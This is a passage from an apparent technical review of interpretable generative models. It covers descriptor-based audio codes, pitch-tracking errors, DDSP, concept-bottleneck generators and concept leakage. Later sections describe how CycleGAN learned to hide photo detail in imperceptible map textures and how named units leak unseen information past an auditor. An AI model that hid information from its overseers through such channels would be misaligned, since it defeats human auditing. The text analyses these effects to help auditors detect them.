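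The kind of measurement mattered more than the number of measurements. When McDermott and Simoncelli matched only the power in each channel, which is close to what LAC's band labels describe, the results resembled noise. On trials where "wind" was one of the wrong answers, listeners chose it 52% of the time. Matching the distribution of strengths within each channel made many sounds resemble water, and listeners wrongly chose "river" on 70% of the trials that offered it. Using four times as many channels brought no significant improvement, but adding the correlations between channels did. *Cascaded Amplitude Modulations in Sound Texture Perception* reports a similar pattern. Recognition was low when the program matched only channel power, and it rose steadily as the program matched more kinds of statistics.

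McDermott and Simoncelli also left out one class of measurement at a time. Listeners generally preferred sounds made with the full set, but they often failed to notice an omission when the original sound was already close to noise on the omitted measurements. This is probably because the program starts from noise, so those properties were about right from the start. The same could happen with LAC, because a missing descriptor does no harm if the synthesiser would have produced the right property anyway. An auditor who tests a code only on sounds that suit its decoder will therefore overrate the code.

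The length of a sound also affects how well listeners can tell it from a similar one. In *Summary statistics in auditory perception*, McDermott, Schemitsch and Simoncelli (2013) played people three excerpts from one texture, two of them identical, and asked which one was different. All three had the same long-term statistics. Listeners did well with short excerpts and got worse as the excerpts grew longer, even though longer excerpts contain more differences. Lengthening the silence between short excerpts had little effect, so the delay alone does not explain the result. McDermott and colleagues conclude that listeners retain mainly a statistical summary of long, dense sounds.

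With a single speaker, or a sparse pattern of five drum hits a second, the effect reversed and listeners improved as the sounds got longer. A list of averages is therefore a good guide to whether two long stretches of rain will sound alike, but a much poorer guide for short or sparse sounds, such as LAC's samples, where people hear the details.

### Errors in the measurements

A label can also be wrong because the pitch was measured incorrectly. LAC measures pitch with YIN, a 2002 algorithm that looks for the time shift at which a waveform best matches itself. A 220-hertz tone repeats every 4.5 milliseconds, but it also matches itself after 9.1 milliseconds, which corresponds to 110 hertz. If YIN picks the longer shift, the label is an octave too low.

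Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pitch Smoothing Using Relative Interval Networks*, measured how often YIN's raw estimates came within half a semitone of the reference pitch. They then scored the same estimates again while ignoring the octave:

| Recordings | Right pitch | Right note in any octave | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo instruments | 87.6% | 91.1% | 3.6 points |
| Singing | 94.9% | 96.0% | 1.1 points |
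| Read speech | 62.4% | 67.7% | 5.4 points |

The last column is the share of moments at which YIN found the right note in the wrong octave. The singing score may be too high, because people made that collection's reference pitches by correcting the output of algorithms such as YIN (Nieradzik, 2025, *SwiftF0*). On the instruments, when YIN came within the half-semitone tolerance, its error averaged only 2.3 hundredths of a semitone. LAC's narrow pitch bins are therefore reasonable for most notes, but the half-bin bound does not account for an occasional error of a whole octave.

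LAC takes the median of the pitch estimates across a sound, which removes a few stray errors but not one that affects most of the sound. Suppose YIN consistently measures a 220-hertz pluck as 110 hertz. The pitch label changes by one word, from "middle fa heart" to "chest fa heart". The error also affects other labels, because all the real components, at 220 hertz, 440 hertz and so on, now count as even-numbered harmonics of 110 hertz. LAC therefore wrongly labels the sound "even-biased" and "recessed-fundamental". The receiver decodes "recessed-fundamental" as a 15% share of the harmonic energy, so it starts by adding a 110-hertz tone that the source never contained.

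Remeasuring the output with the same program may not expose the mistake, because the program can make the same error twice. A second pitch tracker that works differently would be a better check. Nieradzik compared several trackers on singing, synthesised music and synthesised speech, and gave each a score that falls exponentially with the share of octave-sized errors. Converting the scores back gives octave-error rates of roughly 2.5% of moments for pYIN, a later refinement of YIN, and 4% with household noise in the background. The rates for SwiftF0, Nieradzik's own small neural network, are about 0.3% and 0.7%.

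Using such a network would put a trained component inside LAC's measuring program. This wouldn't necessarily make the code less readable, since the result is still a frequency in hertz and anyone can test the network on tones of known pitch. But it would make individual mistakes harder to explain.

Other descriptors fail less dramatically but have larger average errors. Kazazis and colleagues found errors of 36% to 37% for attack slope in both toolboxes, and 31% for spectral irregularity in the only toolbox that could complete that test. LAC has labels for both properties.

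Sometimes the definition itself is wrong. Kazazis and colleagues give an example from the inharmonicity formula of Peeters and colleagues. In a note with a fundamental of 100 hertz, a component at 190 hertz is only slightly out of tune with the harmonic at 200, while one at 150 hertz is as far from a harmonic as it can be. But the formula gives the sound with the 150-hertz component a lower inharmonicity value, because as printed it keeps the minus sign when a component is too low, so −50 counts as less than −10. LAC's inventory defines inharmonicity only as an average relative deviation of the components from their ideal frequencies. This doesn't specify whether to drop the sign, so two agents that write their own code could handle it differently.

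### What the words mean to a listener

Even an accurate measurement can come with a misleading word. Rossi and Rodolà had an AI agent generate the vocabulary "on a best-effort basis" and did not optimise it, and they report no test of the words with listeners. Some of the labels conflict with ordinary usage:

- "Infrasonic" applies to any sound whose waveform crosses zero fewer than 100 times a second. A 40-hertz tone crosses 80 times, so it gets this label, although the word normally refers to sound too low to hear and 40 hertz is close to the lowest string of a bass guitar.
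- "Sustained" refers to a small difference between the peak and the average level. A steady beep qualifies even if it lasts only a hundredth of a second.
- "Centered" means that the energy is concentrated 25% to 40% of the way through the sound, which is before the middle.

None of these is an error in the code, since the receiver looks up the definitions and decodes each label as intended. A person who knows the glossary can do the same, but one who relies on everyday English will misread a correct sentence, perhaps confidently. This can happen even when a code is readable in Rossi and Rodolà's sense, meaning that a person needs no software to decode it.

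A designer could instead start by surveying listeners. Rossi and Rodolà mention SocialEQ, a 2013 project by Cartwright and Pardo that asked members of the public for words such as "warm" and the changes in frequency balance they associated with each word. Labels from such a survey would at least be based on how some people use the words.

Descriptor codes would still be coarse. In *Evaluating Latent Space Structure in Timbre VAEs*, Cameron and Blackwell (2026) trained three versions of a sound generator on 1,771 electric guitar notes. The first learned from the sounds alone. The second also received the pitch and one of 19 descriptive words with an intensity, and the third received the sounds, the pitch and seven calculated ratings for qualities such as brightness and roughness. They then scored how well each version's learned latents separated the 19 words among notes of the same pitch,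 on a scale from −1 to 1 where a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. The sound-only version scored 0.053, the version with words 0.026 and the version with ratings 0.078.

All three scores are low, so the differences between them are weak evidence. Cameron and Blackwell suggest that words scored poorly because two samples labeled "bright" can differ widely in their acoustics. They did not ask listeners, though, and the words in their collection stood for guitar effect settings rather than people's descriptions of what they heard. The result is therefore better evidence about how well words work as training data than about how well they explain a sound.

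The numbers behind the words are also an imperfect measure of what listeners hear. *A comparison of approaches to timbre descriptors* notes that music software uses many descriptors, while parts of music psychology rely on only a small set to explain perceived timbre. Kazazis (2020), in *Psychophysical scaling of timbre-related audio descriptors*, adds that most timbre research has looked for correlations between descriptors and the dimensions along which listeners judge sounds to differ. A correlation can show that brighter sounds tend to have higher centroids, but not whether the step from 600 to 1,900 hertz sounds larger or smaller than the step from 2,100 to 4,900. An auditor would need to know this to judge how serious a change is.

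Measurements modeled on hearing seem to capture sounds better. When McDermott and Simoncelli replaced the ear-like filters in their model with evenly spaced ones and kept the number of statistics the same, listeners found the resulting textures less like the originals. LAC's 24 frequency bands follow a standard model of hearing, but its centroid and roll-off are in plain hertz.

The start of a sound is harder to describe accurately. In *Validating Attack Phase Descriptors Obtained by the Timbre Toolbox and MIRtoolbox*, Nymoen, Danielsen and London (2017) asked 17 people to shift a series of clicks until it lined up with each of eight instrumental sounds. The click positions had a standard deviation of 7 milliseconds for bright sounds with a fast attack and up to 18 milliseconds for dark, slow ones. Both toolboxes, at their default settings, predicted the perceived attack inaccurately. Nymoen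 and colleagues found that the programs smoothed the volume curve too heavily to follow a fast attack, such as a bass drum's.

LAC's boundary between "swift-onset" and "moderate-onset" is at 3.2 milliseconds, so its labels are finer than the distinctions the listeners made when they placed the beat. The difference may still be audible, since a faster attack can sound sharper without seeming to come earlier. But "moderate-onset" covers attacks of 3.2 to 10 milliseconds, so a reader who takes it to mean a noticeably gradual start will be wrong.

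The right word for a sound may also depend on what made it. AudioCommons' *D5.3 Evaluation report on the first prototypes of the timbral characterisation tools* describes separate evaluations, for kick drums, pianos, cymbals and snares, of a program that predicts how hard a sound seems. LAC uses the same bins for all sounds, so a cymbal and a bass note with a centroid of 1,800 hertz are both "warm", although a musician would probably call the cymbal dull and the bass note bright.

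## Can a trained generative model be given a readable layer?

People chose every part of LAC's code in advance, which makes it readable but limits it to short, simple sounds. Trained models can reproduce much more, so several research groups have tried to make only part of a trained model readable. Some have a network operate a synthesiser with named controls, some train a latent to follow named descriptors, and others insert a layer of named concepts. Most of these designs also keep some unnamed numbers, which can carry much of the content.

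### Networks that operate a synthesiser

In differentiable digital signal processing (DDSP), a neural network sets the controls of a synthesiser instead of producing a waveform directly. The synthesiser's standard audio components are written so that a training program can trace errors in the sound back to the network's settings. In *DDSP*, Engel, Hantrakul and colleagues (2020) trained such a model to rebuild four-second recordings of single instruments. A pitch tracker supplies the fundamental frequency, a fixed formula supplies the loudness, and a small trained network compresses a description of the spectrum into *z*, a learned latent of 16 numbers. The model takes all three as inputs at 250 moments in each recording.

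A decoder network converts them into synthesiser settings. The harmonic part of the sound is then

*x*(*n*) = Σ *A*(*n*) *c*ₖ(*n*) sin *φ*ₖ(*n*)

where *A*(*n*) is the overall amplitude at sample *n*, *c*ₖ(*n*) is the share of the *k*th harmonic, and the phase *φ*ₖ(*n*) advances at *k* times the fundamental frequency. The synthesiser adds filtered noise and, in one version, the reverberation of a room.

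A person can plot and read the pitch and loudness curves, which together have 500 numbers per recording, but not *z*, which has 4,000. The synthesiser settings also have names, such as the share of the twelfth harmonic. But there are 166 settings at each of 1,000 moments, which makes about two and a half times as many numbers as in the waveform, so they don't usefully limit how much information can pass through them.

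Pitch is a very reliable control because it goes straight to the oscillators. On a collection of single notes, the average pitch error was 0.02 on the scale Engel and colleagues used, compared with 1.00 for WaveRNN, a conventional neural synthesiser with the same inputs. The error rose to 0.80 when the model inferred the pitch instead of receiving it as an input. An auditor can also switch off components. For example, bypassing the reverberation made a violin sound as if it were played in a room without echoes.

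Even the pitch control has a second effect, since the decoder network also uses the pitch to choose the harmonics. When Engel and colleagues lowered a violin by an octave, they changed the pitch only at the synthesiser, because the decoder produces unrealistic harmonics if its inputs are far outside the range it was trained on.

The researchers expect *z* to hold the timbre, because pitch and loudness arrive separately, but they acknowledge that neither the design nor the training strictly enforces this. When they blended the *z* of two notes, the spectral centroid, a measure of brightness, moved smoothly from one note's value to the other's. So *z* affects brightness, but an auditor can't tell from this result what else it holds.

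The violin model has no *z*. It takes only the pitch and loudness curves from the source, and it learned everything else from 13 minutes of one violinist's playing. When someone sings into it, it outputs a violin sound. An auditor can see from the design that the singer's words and tone of voice have no input of their own. But the output contained breathing noises where the singer had pronounced unvoiced syllables, so the two curves still carried some information about the words.

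Some later systems have more named inputs, and others rely more on unnamed ones. *MIDI-DDSP* (2021) added controls for the expression of each note. *Fast, High-Quality and Parameter-Efficient Articulatory Synthesis using Differentiable DSP* (2024) drives a speech synthesiser with pitch, loudness and measured movements of the speaker's mouth, all of which have physical meanings. *NaturalL2S* (2025), which generates speech from video of a speaker's lips, uses a readable predicted pitch curve but represents the words in a learned embedding that people can't read. Its synthesiser also produces only a coarse signal to guide a later stage, so listeners don't hear the named components directly.

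*WhispSynth* (2026) creates whispered speech by dividing sound into harmonics and noise. The harmonic source is a sawtooth wave, in which the *k*th harmonic has a strength of 1/*k* before filtering. The noise source has no pitch. These named parts are useful even though trained networks set the filters, because separating out the noise gives speech without the harmonic part.

### Latents trained to follow descriptors

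A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps each input to a range of likely latents, and training pulls these ranges toward a standard bell curve. Similar sounds tend to end up close together, but training doesn't assign a meaning to any single number in the latent. Engineers can add a term to the training score that encourages the latent to reflect chosen descriptors.

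Natsiou, Longo and O'Leary (2023), in *Interpretable Timbre Synthesis using Variational Autoencoders Regularized on Timbre Descriptors*, trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on about 102,000 instrument notes. They described each moment of a note with 12 numbers: the fundamental frequency, the strengths of the first seven harmonics and the energy in four higher bands. The VAE compressed the description of the whole note into 14 numbers. To make the model more interpretable, they added a penalty for errors in spectral centroid and attack time. This raised the reconstruction error by a fifth, from 0.0432 to 0.0518, and lowered a similarity score from 0.9515 to 0.9414.

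In return, a plot of the latents shows different instruments in different regions. The paper has no matching plot for the version without the penalty, so it is hard to know how much the penalty contributed. Natsiou and colleagues also don't match any of the latent's 14 numbers to brightness or attack, or test the effect of changing one. A person could read the 12 input numbers more easily than the latent.

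Natsiou and colleagues describe an earlier music model in which the first four of 256 latent numbers directly represent rhythmic complexity, note range, note density and the average jump between notes. A user knows where to find these four properties, but the other 252 numbers have no names.

The guitar study by Cameron and Blackwell allows a comparison between kinds of label. Besides separating the 19 descriptive words at a fixed pitch, they measured compactness (how tightly notes with the same word cluster) and pitch consistency (how regularly a word at a given intensity is positioned across pitches). Compactness is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the average distance between notes with the same word. Pitch consistency is 1/(1 + *σ*), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the distances between notes with the same word and intensity.

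| Version | Compactness | Implied *d* | Pitch consistency | Implied *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds only | 0.0525 | 18.0 | 0.335 | 2.0 |
| With the 19 words | 0.0530 | 17.9 | 0.206 | 3.9 |
| With seven calculated ratings | 0.0630 | 14.9 | 0.378 | 1.6 |

The calculated ratings did best on both measures. The words hardly affected compactness and made pitch consistency worse than it was with no labels. However, both scores also rise if an engineer shrinks every number in the latent, a change the decoder can undo without altering any sound.

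A more serious problem for an auditor is that all three versions keep a latent of 128 unnamed numbers, organised mainly by pitch. Two of the versions also give the decoder the pitch as a named input, but the latent still encodes it. Changing the pitch label without changing the latent would therefore give the decoder conflicting information. Cameron and Blackwell did not test which of the two would determine the pitch of the output, and they did not measure output quality.

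### A layer of named concepts

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, put the names inside an image generator. Their model has three parts. The first network produces a vector *h*, the concept layer rewrites *h* in terms of concepts such as "smiling", and the last network turns the result into an image. For each concept, the layer calculates two vectors from *h*, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a probability *ĉ* that the concept is present. It then passes on a mixture of the two:

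*w* = *ĉ* *w*⁺ + (1 − *ĉ*) *w*⁻

A user sets *ĉ* to 1 to add a smile. The layer also passes on one extra, unnamed vector, because Ismail and colleagues consider it unrealistic to list every property of a face.

They train the model to minimise

*L* = *L*(task) + *α* *L*(concept) + *β* *L*(orthogonality)

The task loss is the standard loss for that type of generator. The concept loss penalises wrong probabilities for the labeled concepts. The orthogonality loss penalises overlap in direction between the unnamed vector and the named ones, to keep the unnamed vector from duplicating the concepts.

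Two vectors can be at right angles and still contain the same information, though. Suppose the "smiling" vector is (1, 0) for a smile and (−1, 0) for no smile, while the unnamed vector is (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the same two cases. They are orthogonal in both cases, so the orthogonality loss is zero, but anyone could tell from the unnamed vector alone whether the face is smiling.

To measure steering, Ismail and colleagues collected, for each concept, 1,000 generated images in which a separate classifier did not detect it. They switched the concept on, generated the images again and counted how often the classifier then detected it. On faces with eight concepts, steering worked 25.6% of the time for a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that is trained to detect generated images. The figures were 16.3% for a VAE and 13.8% for a diffusion model,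 which makes an image by removing noise step by step. The best conventional methods scored 9.2%, 5.9% and 7.2%, respectively.

The layer helped, but most edits still failed. The success rate for the GAN with the layer varied widely, from 54% for "male" to 8% for "mouth open", where a conventional GAN reached 13.5%. When Ismail and colleagues changed five concepts at once, the conventional GAN averaged 55%, against 36% for the GAN with the layer.

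The loss in image quality seems very small. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Adding the layer changed the FID from 9.0 to 9.1 for a GAN, 9.1 to 9.3 for a diffusion model and 8.4 to 8.2 for a VAE. But this depends on the unnamed vector. When Ismail and colleagues removed it from a GAN, the named concepts alone could not carry enough information to produce good faces. The FID rose to 44.1, and steering success fell from 25.6% to 16.5%.

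The layer makes some faults easier to find. Ismail and colleagues trained one model with correct labels and another with random ones. The second model's accuracy on new images stayed at chance, which revealed the problem during training. In another test, they swapped the labels of the painters Thomas Kinkade and Vincent van Gogh and added 1,000 pictures of cups of water labeled "empty". Switching on "Kinkade" then produced a van Gogh, and the "empty" cup had water in it. From each of these failures, a person could tell which labels in the training data to check.

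The method for explaining individual images is less convincing. It ranks concepts by probability to show which are most important for an image, but a probability indicates whether a concept is present, not how much the output depends on it. The unnamed vector has no probability, so it can never appear in the ranking, however much it contributes to the output.

### Adding the layer afterwards

Retraining a generator with labeled images takes a lot of resources. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that leaves a finished generator unchanged and inserts a small encoder and decoder in the middle. The encoder turns the generator's internal vector into concept scores, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them. Eight yes-or-no concepts give 16 named scores, two for each concept, alongside 40 unnamed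 numbers.

During training, the program sometimes swaps the two scores for a concept, leaves the 40 unnamed numbers unchanged and checks whether the image changes as it should. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that this makes the unnamed numbers less likely to encode the named concepts, because a record of the old expression would interfere with the change. This is reasonable, but the decoder could also pass the check by learning to ignore such a record. To see what the unnamed numbers encoded, the researchers looked at the ten images with the highest value for each one. One number was high for faces with earrings and another for faces with sunglasses.

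Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a different way to edit. A program searches for a small change to the internal vector that makes the encoder predict the desired concept, then sends the changed vector directly to the rest of the generator. This doesn't use the inserted decoder, so they built a simpler version without one, called a concept controller. These are the results for a face generator:

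| Method | Image passes through the concept layer | Steering success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | no | – | 7.66 |
| Layer inserted, no edit | yes | – | 9.52 |
| Layer inserted, scores swapped | yes | 40% | 9.65 |
| Layer used only to guide the search | no | 62% | 7.67 |
| Concept controller with search | no | 68% | 7.65 |

Both steering and image quality were better when the image did not pass through the readable layer. A concept controller is essentially a probe combined with a search, and Kulkarni and colleagues accept that it does not make the generator interpretable. A good steering score is therefore no evidence that a model has a readable layer. Steering scores do seem to reflect visible changes, since human judges found a smile in 77% of the images edited by swapping scores, while the automatic classifier found one in 66%.

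In diffusion models, much of the content bypasses the layer. Kulkarni and colleagues number the noise levels from 0 to 999 and use the layer only below 400, leaving the original model to handle noisier images, which are too unclear for the layer to predict concepts. Even below 400, the half-finished image passes from one step to the next without going through the layer. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that inserted bottlenecks suit single-step generators such as GANs better than multi-step models, and proposes putting named channels in the latent that the model denoises.

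### Designs with no unnamed vector

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CoCo-Bot*, object that unnamed numbers at the bottleneck undermine its purpose. Their design, which Kim, Lee and colleagues revised in *EnCoBo* (2025) and which is now called CoBELa, drops both the unnamed numbers and the inserted decoder. For each concept *k*, a trained network gives a latent *v* an energy *e*ₖ(*v*), and the total is

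*E*(*v*) = Σ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ(*v*)

with a weight of 1 for a concept the user wants and −0.001 for one the user wants to exclude. Starting from a random latent, the program makes repeated small changes that lower the total. An existing image generator then turns the result into a face.

With eight concepts, the faces matched the requested labels 75.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the design of Kulkarni and colleagues. The FID was 9.74, compared with 9.77. Random guessing would score about 50% on evenly balanced concepts. Removing the unnamed numbers therefore did no visible harm here, unlike in the GAN of Ismail and colleagues.

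The likely reason is that content the concepts don't name now enters elsewhere. Eight yes-or-no concepts allow only 256 descriptions, but the generator can produce far more faces. The remaining differences between faces have to come from the random starting point, the energy networks and the image generator, which is a network nobody can read. Training also requires the energies to add up to a model of realistic latents in general, so the energy for "smile" may affect more than smiles. Kim and colleagues saw no unwanted changes in their examples, but they don't report measuring them.

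Molecules allow a stricter test, because software can determine exactly whether a molecule contains a given structure. In *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026) trained a VAE on about 134,000 small molecules. The model's concepts are standard yes-or-no tests for features such as a four-membered ring. They describe a model that maps the latent to the concepts and the concepts to the molecule, with no unnamed vector.

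Balaji and colleagues' smallest concept sets contain ten concepts each. If each concept carried only a yes or a no, the decoder could produce at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different molecules. But 10,000 samples with one of these sets gave about 5,800 different valid molecules. Either the concept units carry more than a yes or a no, or some information reaches the decoder another way. Balaji and colleagues suspect that the extra information leaks through the named units.

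The layer did not clearly harm the output. The chemical counterpart of the FID improved from 6.60 to between 4.49 and 6.14, depending on the concept set, while the share of chemically valid molecules went from 74% to between 69% and 74%. But the layer described the output poorly, since its concepts agreed with the finished molecule only 62% to 71% of the time.

Balaji and colleagues also checked whether switching on one concept left the others unchanged, comparing the bottleneck with a VAE that simply receives the concepts as an extra input:

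| Concept set | Model | Target concept appeared | Other concepts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 balanced | Concepts as extra input | 16% | 78% |
| 10 balanced | Bottleneck | 32% | 55% |
| 10 balanced | Concept controller | 19% | 67% |
| 35 uncorrelated | Concepts as extra input | 15% | 79% |
| 35 uncorrelated | Bottleneck | 14% | 73% |
| 35 uncorrelated | Concept controller | 13% | 71% |

In the first set, the bottleneck doubled the success rate but caused many more off-target changes, which would not show up in a comparison that reported only the target. Two unrelated molecules would agree on roughly half of a set of balanced concepts, so a score of 55% is low, although invalid molecules may partly explain it.

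Some failures occur because no real molecule has the requested combination of features. Similarly, a LAC user can ask for a "bright" sound but leave the frequency bands describing a warm one. Balaji and colleagues therefore tried replacing the requested combination with the nearest one in the training data that included the target. With 35 balanced concepts, this raised the bottleneck's success rate from 18% to 32%, but the user has to accept changes to several concepts to get the one they wanted.

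### What a working control leaves open

In all these designs, the output depends on a named part, *c*, and on everything else that reaches the decoder, *u*, including random noise. A steering test changes *c*, keeps *u* fixed and checks whether the named property changes. Passing shows that *c* has an effect, but not what *u* does, because *u* never varies. For example, a model whose *c* encodes a face's smile could pass even if *u* determines the hair, background and age and also encodes the smile.

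Most of the tests also don't measure changes in the rest of the output. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that an edit from "not smiling" to "smiling" could change the hair color without affecting their score. In some of their own examples, hair or skin color did change when they pushed a concept beyond its normal range. The molecular study's check on other concepts is better, but it covers only properties already on the list.

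A more direct test would keep *c* fixed and swap *u* between two samples. With DDSP, an auditor could combine a flute's pitch and loudness curves with a trumpet's *z* and measure the result. Any change in pitch or loudness would show that *z* affects properties that have their own controls, and the other changes would show what *z* contributes. Engel and colleagues came closest to this test when they blended each input separately and reported that pitch and loudness followed their own controls. Measuring more descriptors could show whether *z* also affects the attack or the amount of noise.

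## Can a readable layer carry information its reader does not see?

Swapping the unnamed inputs between two samples would show what those inputs contribute, but not whether the readable part also carries information its reader does not see. Even an ordinary picture can carry such information. The best-known case, from 2017, involves a model that turns aerial photographs into street maps.

### Photographs hidden in maps

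CycleGAN is a pair of image networks that learn together. One network, *F*, turns an aerial photograph *x* into a map, and the other, *G*, turns a map *y* into a photograph. The training images don't come in matching pairs, so *F* never receives the correct map for a photograph. Instead, two additional networks penalise any output that doesn't look like a real map or a real photograph. A further penalty, the cycle-consistency loss, measures how much an image changes on a round trip:

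‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖ + ‖*F*(*G*(*y*)) − *y*‖

These aims conflict because a street map doesn't show details such as the color of a roof or the position of each tree, so many different photographs should produce the same map. If *F* leaves these details out, *G* cannot reliably reconstruct them, and the loss penalises its errors. If *F* draws them visibly, the result no longer looks like a map. Training can reduce both penalties if *F* adds the details as a very faint pattern and *G* learns to decode it.

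Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found hidden information in the maps generated by a model they had trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The same area was plain gray in the map the model made from it, but the dots reappeared in the right places when the model turned the map back into a photograph.

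Several tests confirmed that the information was in the map. Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast and found a fine texture, absent from a real map, in areas that had looked blank. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as heavier noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction, whereas noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect. Most of the hidden information was therefore in faint differences between neighboring pixels.

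In another test, they pasted a tree onto a field in the photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how the map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, *G* produced a photograph with both trees. The change for a single tree extended far beyond the tree's position on the map, but the part near that position was enough for *G* to reproduce the tree.

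The two networks also seem to have adapted to each other. Chu and colleagues could get *G* to produce a photograph of their choice by making invisible changes to almost any map, and the changes needed became smaller as training went on.

An auditor who compared the photograph with the map would see no dots in the map and report that they had disappeared, but *G* still received information about them.

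### Three routes for unseen information

Concept bottlenecks have a similar conflict in their training. One part of the loss rewards each named unit for predicting its concept, and another rewards the whole model for a correct final answer, such as a bird's species. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the loss trains each unit to encode its concept but does not penalize it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still predict its concept.

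Leakage is the information that a named unit carries beyond its concept. To define it, let *C*ᵢ be the true label for concept *i*, *Ĉ*ᵢ the value that the unit passes on, and *Y* the target. Leakage about the task occurs when the unit's value is more informative about the target than the true label is:

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumor looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describe. Training may lead the model to encode some information about the spread in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value would then unknowingly change the model's evidence about the spread as well.

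Leakage between concepts occurs when a unit is too informative about a different concept:

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ)

In a face generator, the value for "smiling" might also indicate whether the person wears glasses. If a user switches "glasses" off, the "smiling" value still indicates glasses, so they may stay in the image.

Side channels are easier to find than leakage because they appear in the model's design as separate, unnamed inputs to the next stage. Leakage doesn't appear in the design, so an auditor has to measure it.

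Most of this research concerns classifiers. A generator has no single target *Y*, but an auditor can use any property of the source instead. The molecule generator of Balaji and colleagues produced more different molecules than its ten concepts could distinguish, so its concept layer probably carried information that a reader would not see.

### Right answers from irrelevant concepts

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment by Mahinpei and others on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". The experimenters removed every 3 and 4 from the images, so the true label for both concepts was always "no", which gives no clue about whether a digit is odd or even. A model that used only these labels would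 be right about half the time, but this one was right about 69% of the time.

This happened because the units passed on soft values, numbers between 0 and 1, instead of a plain yes or no. For example, a typical 8 might get a value of 0.04 for "is a 3", because the shapes are similar, while a typical 1 might get 0.001. Both values mean "no", but the next stage can learn that the higher one usually comes from an even digit.

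The size of the leak has a lower limit. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, an accuracy of 69% requires at least

1 + 0.69 log₂ 0.69 + 0.31 log₂ 0.31 ≈ 0.11 bits

of information about the answer per image. The true labels supply none, so all of this is leakage.

Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with a very simple second stage that looks up the three training images with the most similar concept values. It was right 67% of the time with soft values and 51% when they rounded the values to 0 or 1.

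They also made artificial data in which the cause is easier to see. The points form four clusters at different heights, and the concept is whether a point is in the upper half. If the unit simply applies the standard formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ʰ) to the height *h*, the cluster centers get these values:

| Height | Soft value | Rounded value | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | no | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | no | 1 |
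| 1 | 0.73 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | yes | 1 |

The rounded value does not help predict the target, because each rounded answer covers one cluster from each target class. The soft values keep all four clusters apart. On this data, Lockhart and colleagues measured 86% accuracy with soft values and 50% with rounded ones.

Rounding also discards information that a person might want. In another data set, all the points with one target value lay where the concept was truly ambiguous, and rounded values gave an accuracy of 52%. Lockhart and colleagues then ran the concept network many times with random parts switched off, rounded each result and took the average. This raised accuracy to 95%, while accuracy on the MNIST task stayed at 50%. They regard the averages as free of leakage because the averages reflect only how uncertain the network is. The formal definition would still count them as leakage,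 since they are more informative about the target than the true labels are. But a reader can understand an average as a sign that the model is unsure, and cannot interpret the difference between 0.04 and 0.001.

### Measuring leakage

High accuracy does not rule out hidden information, as a comparison by Parisini and colleagues shows. They trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional objects, and both predicted the six concepts and the target almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced each concept's soft value with its true label, exactly 0 or 1. The soft values already rounded to the correct labels, so this should not have affected a model that relied only on the concepts. One model's accuracy remained perfect, but the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The only difference between them was that the second model's training had put less weight on the concepts.

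To measure leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues use a score that compares each unit with its true label:

max(0, [*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) − *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)] / *H*(*Y*))

where *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the target. A second score does the same for pairs of concepts. Across eight data sets, the correlation between the task score and the damage caused by inserting the true labels ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

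The scores also helped identify causes of leakage. Leakage rose when training put little weight on the concepts, and when the units could pass on a wider range of values than the labels required. Removing some concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a final stage too simple to calculate the target from the true concepts increased it in seven of nine.

The results for concept vectors are directly relevant to generators, because Parisini and colleagues tested classifiers that use the same mixtures of "present" and "absent" vectors as the image generator of Ismail and colleagues. More training on the concepts made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the other concepts. These models can respond well to corrections even when they leak heavily, so a successful edit is not evidence that a vector contains information about only its own concept.

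Researchers disagree about whether rounded values can leak. Parisini and colleagues say they cannot when the two stages learn separately, and their leakage scores for such models were close to zero. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites Mahinpei and others (2021) as evidence that rounded values do leak, though less than soft ones. Differences in training may partly explain the disagreement. If the two stages learn together, a unit's single bit can encode something more useful than its concept. Even with separate training, a unit's mistakes can carry information. For example, if the unit for "is a 3" wrongly outputs "yes" for some 8s, a wrong "yes" is a sign of an even digit.

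The measure that Makonnen and colleagues propose would include such mistakes. It is the information that all the units together add about the target for someone who already has the true labels:

*I*(*Y*; *Ĉ* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *Ĉ*, *C*)

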